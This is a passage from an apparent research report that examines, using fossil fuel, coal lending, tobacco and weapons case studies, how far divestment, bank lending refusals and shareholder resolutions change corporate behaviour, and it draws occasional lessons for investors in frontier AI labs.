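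The coalition has since lost some of its biggest members. In 2023 it announced that it would move from asking companies for disclosure to asking them to act on their plans. By then, American politicians were accusing its members of colluding against the oil industry. In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan's asset management arm left, and BlackRock limited its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and engagement. State Street and BlackRock had supplied the votes that put Karsner on Exxon's board less than three years earlier.

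## Fossil fuels: selling shares and refusing loans

Many investors who worry about climate change promised to sell their fossil fuel shares rather than try to win votes at Exxon or BP. The campaign for this took off in 2012, when the American climate group 350.org asked institutions to immediately stop buying fossil fuel companies' shares and bonds, and to sell their existing holdings within five years. These sales seem to have had very little effect on the companies' finances. Banks that stopped lending to coal companies had a much larger effect.

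### What the pledges add up to

By November 2025, 1,667 institutions managing a combined $40.76 trillion had publicly promised some kind of divestment, according to CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). They include universities, churches, pension funds, health organisations and governments. Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment ‘nearing tipping point’* (2024) reported that nearly two-thirds of universities had said they would divest, based on data from universities that take part in its sustainability rankings. Those universities probably care more about the subject than others do.

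The $40.76 trillion counts everything these institutions manage, including government bonds, property and shares in supermarkets, so it is easy to misread. Stand.earth, the campaign group that keeps the tally, encouraged the misreading when the headline of its *New Report* (2021) described an earlier total of $39.2 trillion as capital "blocked from fossil fuels". Most of that money was never in fossil fuels.

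Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, estimated that public pension funds and British and American universities typically had between 2% and 5% of their assets in fossil fuel shares. At that rate, the institutions that have pledged to divest would own between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion of these shares. They have probably sold much less, because the tally includes partial pledges and some institutions take years to carry out their pledges.

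Universities got most of the publicity for divestment, but they had little to sell. In 2013 American university endowments together held about $10 billion of fossil fuel shares, while Exxon alone was worth $407 billion.

### Money and stigma

The organisers wanted fossil fuel companies to leave their reserves in the ground or switch to cleaner energy, and they wanted governments to ban new drilling or tax carbon. Ansar and colleagues, whose study the environmental charity WWF-UK helped to fund, expect that other investors would quickly buy the shares and the price would not fall much, which agrees with Berk and van Binsbergen's formula. They therefore reject the common assumption that divestment forces a company to change by causing it financial hardship.

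They expected stigma to have a much larger effect. A company with a bad name may have trouble attracting staff, customers and suppliers, and politicians may prefer not to be seen with it. If the campaign also persuades people that a carbon tax is coming, investors who care only about money will expect lower profits and pay less for the shares. In that case, the universities' sales help lower the share price only through the publicity they create.

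They compare Exxon with the Russian oil company Rosneft, which produced slightly more oil per day in 2013 but was worth only $88 billion. They attribute the gap to the stigma of Rosneft's weak corporate governance and suggest that Exxon's valuation could fall in a similar way. The comparison isn't very convincing, because investors in a company controlled by the Russian state have good reason to doubt that they will ever see the profits. An endowment's disapproval gives Exxon's investors no similar reason.

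Their historical evidence is better. In almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed, campaigners successfully lobbied for laws that restricted the industry. But campaigners and legislators both tend to target industries that are already unpopular, so some of these laws might have passed without the campaigns. Testing this would require a comparison with a similarly unpopular industry that nobody had divested from.

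By 2021 supporters of divestment mostly described their success as stigmatizing the industry. One of them, in Common Dreams' *Climate movement hails mind blowing 40 trillion fossil fuel divestment pledges* (2021), said divestment had helped "rub much of the shine off" the industry. In a University of Cambridge report on divestment, supporters credit the campaign with drawing young people into the environmental movement and spreading the idea of "stranded assets", reserves and plants that lose value early. Critics in the same report call divestment a hollow gesture. The supporters may be right about public debate, but any stigma has not stopped Exxon, the largest American oil company, from since raising its output to the highest level in more than 40 years.

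### The boycott of South Africa

The fossil fuel campaigners took much of their inspiration from the boycott of South Africa under apartheid. In the 1980s, churches, cities and universities, including Harvard and Columbia, sold shares in companies that did business there. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which restricted trade and bank lending. Apartheid ended a few years later, and many people concluded that divestment works.

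Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested the financial part of this story. They examined how share prices moved when legislators or shareholders pressured companies with South African operations, and when companies announced they were pulling out. If investors had expected the boycott to be costly, prices should have dropped at news of the pressure. The announcements had little discernible effect on the companies, the banks that lent to South Africa, or South Africa's own financial markets.

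The main reason they give is that the companies did very little business in South Africa. If a company made 1% of its profits there, losing those profits would lower its value by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought more shares in companies that had left South Africa. If that is right, a few companies got a small reward for leaving, though staying would have cost them almost nothing.

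Ivo Welch went further in a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles (Daily Bruin, 2014). He said that even the 1986 law, a much stronger measure than voluntary sales by a few funds, seemed to have had no economic effect, since the Johannesburg stock exchange did not move significantly. A student campaigner in the audience replied that divestment is a political tool.

The study doesn't contradict the student, because share prices measure what investors expect companies to earn, not how isolated South Africa's government felt or whether the campus protests helped get the 1986 law through Congress. Share prices could even have stayed flat during a successful boycott, if investors thought that sanctions would cut profits but also bring a stable settlement sooner. The study does rule out the claim that selling shares worked by making companies poorer.

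### Banks that stopped lending to coal

When a bank refuses a loan, the company has to find the money elsewhere or do without it, which isn't the case when a university sells its shares. Ansar and colleagues therefore advised campaigners to target lenders, and predicted that coal companies would be the most vulnerable.

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, tested whether this works. They collected the coal policies that 82 banks announced between 2014 and 2021 and matched them to nearly 20,000 loans and bonds of 486 coal companies, which produced about three quarters of the world's coal. Most of the policies covered both the banks' own lending and their work arranging the sale of bonds to other investors.

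Some of the policies restricted little coal financing. Green and Vallee scored each policy from 0 to 1 according to how many types of coal financing it would ban by 2030. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out financing new coal power plants and one especially destructive kind of mining, scored 0.14. Barclays, which was also phasing out loans to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93.

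A simple comparison of companies that lost their banks with companies that kept them would be misleading, because a bank might drop coal precisely when its coal customers are failing. Green and Vallee instead measured each company's exposure from the banks it had used in 2009–2013, before any of these policies existed:

exposure = sum over banks of (bank's share of the company's past borrowing × strength of that bank's policy)

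A company that raised half its debt through Barclays and half through MUFG would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.54, once both policies were in full force. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country, so that a national carbon tax or cheap local gas would affect both sides of the comparison.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the typical difference between companies, reduced a company's annual borrowing by about 20%. Borrowing fell most at small companies, mining companies and companies that did little besides coal. The companies did not replace the lost loans by issuing shares, and Green and Vallee found no sign that they switched to banks without coal policies, although existing lenders may have quietly taken larger portions of some loans.

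After 2015, the same increase in exposure also made a power plant 41% more likely to close in any given year, which would raise a 3% chance of closing to about 4.2%. Before 2015, when few banks had a policy, exposure did not predict closures, which makes it less likely that these banks had just happened to lend to the owners of worn-out plants.

In a draft from January 2024, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal plants, without subtracting emissions from whatever replaced the plants' electricity. In the version published in 2025, they put the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons. Either figure is large for a private initiative but small compared with the coal industry's emissions. In the draft, they projected that the existing policies would deliver about an eighth of the cuts in coal power emissions needed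 by 2050 for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

### Why a lender is harder to replace than a shareholder

Someone buying $10,000 of coal shares needs to know very little about the company. Millions of people could buy them, and any buyer can sell them the next day. A bank that lends $500 million to a mine has to study the mine, its contracts and its management, then wait many years to be repaid. Few banks are large enough and know the industry well enough to do this, and many of them lend mainly in their own region. A bank replacing a previous lender also has to consider why that lender left.

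Coal companies also have to keep borrowing, because mines and power plants are expensive to build and loans fall due. Kevin Ball, the finance chief of the Australian producer Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that the company's banks supported it well. Three years later he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

The number of banks that leave also matters. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt. Green and Vallee contrast this with Sachdeva and colleagues' (2023) study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customers. Only a few banks were involved, and the customers they dropped replaced all of the lost credit elsewhere. The policies also work only if banks follow them. Haushalter and colleagues (2023) studied earlier promises to stop financing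 mines that blast the tops off mountains, and found no evidence that the banks had reduced their lending to the companies concerned.

It is unclear how long the pressure on coal will last. In late 2024 and early 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promise to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 (Peyton, 2025, *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector*). But a bank that leaves the alliance can still refuse to finance new coal plants. Green and Vallee's estimates hardly changed when they allowed for banks' broader climate commitments, so the pressure seems to have come from the banks' specific rules about coal. If American banks drop those rules too, coal companies there will find it easier to borrow.

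### When dearer capital makes a polluter worse

The coal results are hard to reconcile with Hartzmark and Shue's warning that brown firms pollute more when their capital becomes more expensive. More expensive capital could plausibly have this effect because it makes future savings worth less today. Suppose a steelmaker can buy a cleaner furnace now that will save it $100 in ten years. If its investors demand a return of 5% a year, that saving is worth $61 today, but at 10% it is worth only $39. The old furnace is already paid for and earns money this year, so more expensive capital gives the steelmaker a reason to keep running it.

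They also object to how sustainable investors reward companies. Many of these investors look at percentage cuts in emissions. By this measure, a software company that halves its emissions from 50 tons to 25 does far better than a cement maker that goes from 1,000,000 tons to 990,000, although the cement maker's cut is 400 times as large. A fund that favours the software company gives the cement maker little reason to reduce its emissions.

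The strongest evidence against the claim that limiting polluters' access to capital always makes them dirtier comes from the coal plants. When their owners had trouble borrowing, more of the plants closed, and emissions fell at those that stayed open, probably because the owners ran them less. Green and Vallee had emissions data for only 396 sites in the United States, Europe and Australia, so this may not hold elsewhere.

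Both findings could be true. A company whose financing becomes somewhat more expensive may put off buying a cleaner furnace and run the old one for longer, while a company that cannot get a loan at all may be unable to pay for the repairs that keep an old plant going. Coal plants also have few clean improvements to postpone, so closing the plant is often the main way to cut its emissions. Hartzmark and Shue's result is less of a concern for investors who only sell shares, because their sales barely change the cost of capital.

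### The next owner

Suppose a power company sells a coal plant because its shareholders want lower emissions. The company's reported emissions fall by the amount the plant emits, and its investors can report a cleaner portfolio, but the plant still has the same boilers and customers. If the new owner is a private firm, there may be no annual meeting where anyone can ask about the plant.

Green and Vallee cite two studies of what happens after such sales. Duchin and colleagues (2022) found that environmental and social concerns lead companies to sell polluting assets, and that pollution neither rises nor falls under the new owners. Andonov and Rauh (2023) found that private, institutional and foreign owners owned only 11% of American coal-fired capacity.

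When investors sell their shares, the buyers also get the votes. Ansar and colleagues, like van Binsbergen, worried that those buyers may care less about the company's conduct. A large enough sale by climate-minded funds could change the result of a contest as close as the one for Karsner's seat at Exxon.

### When refusing money works

On this evidence, withholding money changes what a company does when it needs new funds and few others will supply them. Coal companies had to borrow, and most of the banks that knew their business were pulling back at the same time. The customers in Operation Choke Point also needed credit, but plenty of other lenders were available. A profitable oil company can fund new wells from its earnings, so it can ignore both its former shareholders and a reluctant bank. Frontier AI labs need a great deal of outside money, so the effect of withholding it depends on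 how many other investors are willing to provide it.

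## Tobacco: divestment, shareholder resolutions and what cut smoking

Coal companies' need to keep borrowing gave their banks some power over them. Cigarette makers are less vulnerable to that pressure because they take in far more cash than they spend and pay much of it out to shareholders. Pension funds have sold their tobacco shares anyway, and religious investors have been filing proposals at the companies' annual meetings since at least 1980. Smoking fell over the same decades, but investors probably deserve very little of the credit.

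### What selling cost CalPERS

In October 2000 the investment committee of CalPERS, a Californian pension fund, decided to sell the fund's tobacco shares and bonds, but let the outside managers who picked investments for the fund keep their tobacco holdings. The fund's staff recalled in CalPERS's *Review of Tobacco Restrictions* (2016) that the reasons were mainly financial. Tobacco shares had lost over 45% in two years, smokers were suing for enormous damages, and many people thought the industry was about to collapse.

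The tobacco industry settled the lawsuits, expanded abroad and found a new generation of smokers, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Rejects Reinvesting in Tobacco Again*. An investor who put $100 into global tobacco shares at the end of 2002 had about $1,015 by the middle of 2016, compared with $262 from the same investment in the world stock market.

In *Tobacco Divestment Analysis*, Foresti (2016) estimated for Wilshire, CalPERS's consultant, that staying out of tobacco stocks had cost the fund $2.4 billion. The estimate rises to $3.7 billion, or 1.2% of the fund, if each year's loss is compounded at the return the fund earned on its other money. It had lost money by staying out in 14 of the 16 years he counted.

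CalPERS staff found no discernible effect on the tobacco companies' market value, profits or ability to raise money, and recommended lifting the ban. In December 2016 the committee voted 9–3 to keep it and to sell the $550 million of tobacco investments still held by outside managers. Most members said regulation and falling smoking rates made the industry a risky investment, according to CBS News' *CalPERS Votes To Sell All Tobacco Stocks* (2016). Some politicians made a moral argument instead. "We cannot sell our soul for profit," said Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, according to R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers*.

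Newsom's argument is about complicity, so it doesn't depend on whether the sale prevents anyone from smoking. But the $3.7 billion belonged to pensioners and taxpayers, some of whom might have preferred to spend it on preventing smoking. CalPERS also has a legal duty to put its members' benefits first. CalPERS (2026) still generally forbids divestment for social or political goals, on the grounds that it usually just transfers the shares to another investor. This may explain why committee members defended the tobacco ban as a financial judgment.

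That judgment has looked better since the vote. Tobacco shares lagged the market from 2017 to mid-2020, and according to CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021), the ban had gained the fund $856 million since the committee last affirmed it. The committee affirmed it again in March 2021. But Foresti's *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments* (2022) puts the ban's total cost from 2001 to June 2022 at $4.3 billion. It also estimates that the fund's earlier South African divestment cost $6.8 billion, while its ban on coal mining companies gained about $600 million. Whether an investor loses money by selling depends mostly on how the industry does afterwards, and CalPERS sold tobacco when its prospects seemed worst.

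### Why shunned shares can earn more

The fund may also have given up a more predictable reward. Suppose a cigarette maker pays shareholders $10 a share every year. If investors demand a return of 8%, they will pay $125 for a share. If pension funds and universities refuse to own the stock, the remaining investors hold more of it and would lose more from a large lawsuit against the company, so they might demand 10% and pay only $100. The company still pays $10 a share, so anyone willing to hold the stock at that price earns 10% a year instead of 8%.

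*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) tested for this effect in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, or "sin stocks". Institutions owned about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% at similar companies in other industries. The gap came from institutions that are more exposed to public disapproval, such as pension funds, universities, banks and insurers. Mutual funds and hedge funds did not avoid sin stocks. After adjusting for other differences between companies, the paper found that sin stocks were 15–20% cheaper relative to measures such as the value of their assets. Between 1965 and 2006 they also returned 3% to 3.5% a year more than comparable shares.

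Part of that extra return could have been luck, because tobacco companies' legal troubles ended better than investors expected. But when Hong and Kacperczyk left tobacco out, the remaining sin stocks still outperformed by 2.5% a year. They found a similar gap in Canada and seven European countries, although the statistical evidence there was weaker.

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a far smaller gap than this. In 2001, investors applied some kind of social screen to roughly 12% of professionally managed money. Tobacco companies made up about 1.6% of the American stock market in 2016. With those inputs, the formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of at most 0.013 percentage points, even if tobacco shares moved independently of everything else. Either other investors are much slower to buy shunned shares than the formula assumes, or most of the extra return has another cause.

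Researchers have proposed several candidates for the other cause. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) attributes the whole premium to high profits and cautious investment, which predict high returns in other industries too. CalPERS staff found that tobacco companies had earned an average of 52% a year on shareholders' equity, against 13% for companies worldwide. Adamsson and Hoepner (2015), as summarised in Alpha Architect's *Daily Academic Alpha Sin Stock Premiums* (2016), thought the premium came from the good performance of small companies. By contrast, *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers) found a boycott premium that litigation risk doesn't explain. This premium also varied with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors, as it should if they cause it.

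Sin stocks kept earning higher returns between 2009 and 2018, so the dispute is mainly about why. The boycott probably accounts for some of the premium, but much less than 2.5% a year. A safety-motivated investor who plans to hold shunned AI shares and donate the extra return shouldn't count on getting 2.5% a year.

Even if the boycott explained the whole premium, it would have done cigarette makers little harm, because they can fund themselves from earnings, as Exxon can. By contrast, a lab whose valuation fell by 20% would have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount.

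Lenders might have more influence over cigarette makers than shareholders do. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies borrow more than similar companies, perhaps because debt markets attract less public attention. The campaign group Tobacco Free Portfolios asks institutions to withhold financial services from tobacco companies as well as to avoid investing in them (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024, *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*). Evidence from coal suggests that asking institutions to refuse loans is more promising than asking them not to invest. But if banks stopped lending to a cigarette maker, it could cut its dividend and use the cash to repay its debts, which a struggling coal mine could not do.

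### Proposals at Philip Morris and Kimberly-Clark

Between 1980 and 1991, a priest named Michael Crosby and a coalition of religious investors filed shareholder proposals at tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris. They asked for health warnings on every pack sold worldwide, according to SourceWatch's *Shareholder actions against the tobacco industry*. The request was serious because cigarette sales were growing in poor countries, but a company that agreed to it would still have sold the same cigarettes. Religious investors still file proposals at tobacco companies. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility lists a 2026 proposal at Philip Morris International about the plastic in cigarette filters (ICCR, 2026).

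These requests are small because asking a tobacco company to stop making cigarettes has almost no chance of success. CalPERS usually prefers engaging with companies to selling their shares, but its staff did not think it viable to press tobacco companies to drastically reduce or eliminate smoking. Cigarettes are most of what these companies sell, so shareholders who voted to stop making them would destroy most of the value of their own shares.

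In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, diversified shareholders might vote to close tobacco companies even though they would lose money. If every American tobacco company had closed in 2016 and its shares had become worthless, a teacher with $500,000 in American index funds would have lost about $8,000. US health officials estimate that smoking costs the United States more than $300 billion a year. She would need to care only slightly about other people to vote for closure. But shareholders vote on each company separately, and if only Philip Morris closed, its customers could buy another brand. She would bear part of the loss and smoking would hardly fall. A shareholder who wants one AI lab to stop training larger models has the same problem.

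A company that earns only a small part of its revenue from tobacco can give it up much more easily. Kimberly-Clark, best known for Kleenex, also made cigarette paper, and its French subsidiary reprocessed tobacco and helped cigarette makers control nicotine levels. The company was at the industry's international trade show in 1992 (Blum, 1993, *An international conference of the tobacco industry and its allies*). In 1995 a shareholder proposal asked Kimberly-Clark to separate its tobacco business by the following January. Management opposed the proposal, but weeks later, under pressure from religious shareholders and institutional purchasers, it announced that it would spin off the business, which was worth $404 million, according to SourceWatch's *Kimberly Clark*.

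If that account is right, the campaigners had real leverage, because managers did something they had just argued against. But the mills kept running under the new company, Schweitzer-Mauduit. At first they even had the same owners, because in a spin-off a company gives its shareholders the shares of the new company. Schweitzer-Mauduit stayed in the business, and the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter files under its name an article about the "remarkable opportunities" for firms that supply people who roll their own cigarettes (Gay, *Making Their Mark*).

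The spin-off may even have made the business harder to pressure. Kimberly-Clark had a reputation with families and hospitals to protect, while Schweitzer-Mauduit's main customers were cigarette makers. Investors who ask a large technology company to get rid of its AI lab could likewise leave the lab doing the same work under owners who care less about public opinion.

### What reduced smoking

American cigarette consumption began falling in the 1960s, long before CalPERS sold its tobacco shares, and has fallen fairly steadily since. In 1964 a committee convened by the surgeon general, the US government's chief public health official, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warnings on packs the next year and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Tobacco companies had used marketing and their own research to keep public opinion from turning against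 them for about a decade, as Hong and Kacperczyk recount, but they could not do so after the 1964 report.

Governments later added taxes and smoking bans. In November 2016 Californians voted to raise the tax on a pack of cigarettes by $2. Most countries now have national or local laws against smoking in certain places, and some European countries require plain packaging, which makes it harder to build brand loyalty.

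The lawsuits that worried CalPERS led to a settlement in 1998, in which Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Passing such a cost on to smokers raises the price of cigarettes, much as a tax does.

These measures overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But all of them directly affect smokers, by changing what cigarettes cost, where people can smoke or what they know about smoking. Changing who owns Philip Morris does none of these things. If divestment reduced smoking, it must have done so indirectly, by making laws and lawsuits more likely or smoking less respectable.

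Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, argued for the last of these. He told CalPERS that when large institutions sell, they help make the industry seem less normal, which discourages young people from starting to smoke. The idea is reasonable but hard to test, because any effect would be slow and difficult to separate from other causes. The order of events gives it little support. CalPERS sold because of the lawsuits, two years after the 1998 settlement. Californians approved the higher cigarette tax six weeks before the fund voted to sell the rest of its holdings. When CalPERS and Wilshire surveyed about 30 other funds in 2016, only four had divested from tobacco, two of them because a law or regulation required it. In these cases, divestment seems to have been more a result of legal and political pressure than a cause of it.

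Philip Morris's internal documents, many of which became public through litigation, show what worried its executives. By 2000 the company's own research ranked it among the least trusted corporations in the United States, according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, a study of its donations to AIDS charities. That study attributes much of the damage to the company's reputation to documents revealed by lawsuits and whistleblowers. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* traces the company's change of tactics on nicotine in the late 1990s to legal defeats and collapsing public support. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) found in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* that Philip Morris began paying for programmes to help young people quit because it was concerned about regulation.

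These researchers studied charity, addiction and quitting programmes rather than shareholders, so they can't rule out that executives also feared divestment. Their work shows that the company was deeply stigmatised by 2000 and spent money trying to repair its image. Even so, people who bought tobacco shares soon afterwards had made about ten times their money by 2016.

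## Weapons: cluster munitions, nuclear arms and gun makers

Few arms companies depend on cluster munitions the way tobacco companies depend on cigarettes. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over an area as large as a football stadium. Some of the explosives fail to go off at first and kill civilians long after the war. A company that also makes aircraft or warships can drop cluster munitions at little cost, as Kimberly-Clark did with tobacco, and several have. Campaigners credit these exits partly to divestment, and investors probably did play a part, but a lack of orders better explains why the most important American producer stopped.

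The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. By November 2018, 120 countries had joined, but not the United States, Russia, South Korea or Singapore. The treaty also forbids its members to assist anyone in these activities. Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) argue in *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* that this covers buying a producer's shares or lending it money. By their count, 35 governments had said they agreed, and 11 others, including Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, had passed laws against at least some of these investments. Their employer, the Dutch peace group PAX, has published lists of the producers' investors since 2009.

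Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil income and is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.1 trillion. Its independent advisers, the Council on Ethics, recommended excluding cluster munition producers in June 2005, three years before the treaty (Council on Ethics, 2007). Until late 2025, the council investigated companies and published its recommendations, and Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, made the final decision. The bank had to exclude makers of tobacco and certain weapons. For misconduct such as corruption or human rights abuses, it could talk to the company instead.

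The council also reviews excluded companies every year and recommends readmitting those that have stopped the activity that led to their exclusion. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its advice and readmitted 20 in that period. This is close to the tilting strategy of Edmans and colleagues, and the promise to buy shares in companies that stop is believable because the fund holds nearly everything its rules allow. Edmans and colleagues thought permanent exclusion suited controversial weapons better, but a company that gets 1% of its revenue from cluster munitions can correct the harm by giving up that business.

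### Three companies that got out

Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms makers, used to produce an artillery shell containing 64 small explosives. In November 2015 its chief executive, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that the company had left the cluster munitions business, partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about it, according to The Monitor's *Singapore Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. Less than six weeks later, Norway's Council on Ethics recommended readmitting the company to the country's government pension fund (*Recommendation 21 December 2015 to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering*, 2015).

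Executives rarely name investors as a reason for dropping a product, so this is the best evidence that the campaign worked. But the company had few cluster munitions sales left to lose. Singapore had suspended all exports of the weapons in 2008 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After Voting on Resolution L.49.Rev.1*, 2015), and in 2010 the company said it made none for export. The obvious remaining customer was Singapore's own military, and in 2016 a government representative told The Monitor that the country did not intend to buy more. The investors' questions may have done more to secure a public promise than to end production.

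Textron, the American maker of Cessna planes and Bell helicopters, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb. In a filing with the US securities regulator, it blamed reduced orders. Inside Defense reported that sales had relied on foreign customers and so needed approval from the White House and Congress, which the "current political environment" made hard to get. Three months earlier, the US government had suspended transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia, which had used it in Yemen. The United States had not budgeted any new purchases since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*.

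Textron delivered its last cluster munitions in 2017. Orbital ATK, which supplied a key component, also stopped and told a number of investors and banks, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Orbital ATK's exit adds little evidence that investors had influence, because Textron, its customer for the component, was closing the production line anyway.

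Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, moved its cluster munitions business into a new company, Korea Defence Industry (KDI), in November 2020 and sold its whole stake by the end of the year. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021) gives no reason for the sale. In a public statement quoted by the Norwegian pension company KLP (2025), Hanwha said only that it had no remaining ties to KDI and planned never to return to the business. Norway's fund, which had excluded Hanwha since 2007, lifted its exclusion in September 2021, and KLP lifted its own four years later.

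Investors may well have influenced Hanwha's sale, since the company had been on their exclusion lists for 13 years and the sale got it removed. But KDI took over the production, so Hanwha's exit did not remove a producer, and the same was true of Kimberly-Clark's exit from cigarette paper mills.

### How much the investors contributed

None of the three companies' home countries had joined the treaty, so it did not legally require them to stop making cluster munitions. That makes them a better test of investor pressure than a company in a member state, which has to stop whatever its shareholders think. The treaty probably still affected all three indirectly, because more than a hundred governments had promised not to buy cluster munitions and it helped turn opinion against them in countries that hadn't joined. Roos Boer of PAX, in Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering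 stops production of cluster munitions*, said that the treaty's norm was spreading to countries outside it partly because so many financial institutions refused to invest. If she is right, some of the investors' influence came from the treaty, and nobody can fully separate the two.

Textron still had ample investment when it stopped making cluster munitions. PAX found that 49 financial institutions had invested nearly $12.5 billion in the company between June 2012 and April 2016. Investment in all the producers on PAX's list was over $24 billion in 2013, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Over US$24 billion invested in cluster bomb producers worldwide* (2013). The Cluster Munition Coalition (2017) reported that the total had risen to $31 billion by the 2017 edition. Some of the increase may reflect rising share prices, and the list of producers changed between editions, but there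 is no sign that the campaign was depriving these companies of capital.

In 2018 the total dropped to $8.7 billion, which Beenes and Uiterwaal present as progress. But they acknowledge that much of the drop came from removing Textron and Orbital ATK, which had accounted for nearly $25 billion, after the two companies stopped production. Their investors did not have to sell anything for that money to leave the list. Without those two companies, the 2017 total would have been about $6 billion, so investment in the remaining listed producers rose, partly because PAX had added three companies.

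Beenes and Uiterwaal claim that the American exits were "at least partly" the result of pressure from the financial sector. This is possible, because a company with few orders has less reason to put up with awkward questions from its shareholders. But Textron told the regulator that it lacked orders, and it could have got into legal trouble if that filing misled investors. Tan, by contrast, was writing to campaigners and had reason to be polite. The campaign has also had little influence on state-owned producers, most of which PAX leaves off its list because it finds no outside investors in them.

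### Nuclear weapons and their customers

Norway's fund has applied the same compulsory exclusion to companies that make key parts for nuclear weapons. In 2021 the government extended the rule to delivery systems such as submarines. The fund still could not invest in Boeing, Airbus, BAE Systems or Lockheed Martin in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025).

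Lockheed also used to make cluster munitions. Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* lists it, but Norway still kept it out of the fund because of its nuclear work. Norway was boycotting Lockheed over both products, and Lockheed gave up only cluster munitions, which its government was losing interest in, while its government still wanted the nuclear work. Giving up cluster munitions gained it nothing from Norway, so Norway's money is unlikely to have been the reason. Investors that exclude only cluster munitions may have mattered more, and nuclear contracts are also worth far more to a company than cluster bombs were.

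A government that considers nuclear weapons vital to its security will pay what they cost. If a boycott raised a contractor's cost of capital by a few hundredths of a percentage point, the contractor could raise its price to cover the difference. None of the countries with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Norway itself recently signed a £10 billion deal for warships with BAE, a company its fund boycotts. That order probably matters more to BAE than whether the fund owns its shares.

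Governments also buy from frontier AI labs. If a government comes to see a lab as necessary for national security, investors will find it harder to influence the lab, whether they boycott it or own its shares.

### Gun makers and the reports they wrote

In 2018 religious investors, who had been filing proposals at tobacco companies for decades, won shareholder votes at two American gun makers, Sturm Ruger and American Outdoor Brands, then the parent of Smith & Wesson. The investors asked each company to report on how it tracked violence involving its guns, what it was doing to make guns safer, and how gun violence might damage its reputation and finances.

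Ruger's shareholders voted in May, three months after a gunman with a Smith & Wesson rifle killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. They passed the proposal by a large majority, with BlackRock's support, although the board opposed it. Shareholders of American Outdoor Brands passed theirs by a narrower majority in September.

Both companies published reports in February 2019 that mostly defended their existing practices. Neither agreed to systematically track crimes committed with its guns. They doubted that "smart guns", which only an authorised person can fire, were reliable enough or that their customers wanted them. American Outdoor Brands argued that its reputation with gun owners mattered more to the business than its reputation with critics. Neither company stopped selling the semi-automatic rifles that campaigners objected to most, and both had record sales during the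 pandemic, when Americans bought unusually large numbers of guns.

The investors got the reports that the proposals asked for. After the vote, Ruger's chief executive pointed out that the company had to write a report but did not have to change its business. A fund manager interested only in returns can support a report on financial risks, because it costs little and might reveal something useful, but would probably vote against a proposal to stop selling a profitable rifle. Counting majority votes as victories therefore exaggerates the influence of shareholders who want safer products.

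A report can still be useful because it commits a company to a public account of its practices, which journalists, legislators and lawyers can check. It may also show that the company has no plan at all. That could be a real gain if an AI lab keeps its safety testing secret. But shareholders who win a vote for a report will probably get a description of the lab's existing precautions, written by people who think those precautions are adequate.

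### Funds return to defence shares

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led many European investors to reconsider arms makers. The Swedish bank SEB had barred its funds from defence companies in 2021, but in April 2022 it let several funds buy the shares again. The ban had come shortly before defence share prices jumped, much as CalPERS sold its tobacco shares shortly before they recovered. Other managers followed, including Allianz Global Investors, which loosened its limits on defence holdings in 2025.

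Many of these investors had a moral argument as well as a financial one. If Ukraine needs shells to defend itself, a fund that refuses to own shell makers no longer looks obviously more ethical than one that owns them. But the arms companies did not have to reform to get these investors back. These reversals also weaken future boycotts, because a company that expects a boycott to end when political opinion changes has little reason to give up a profitable product.

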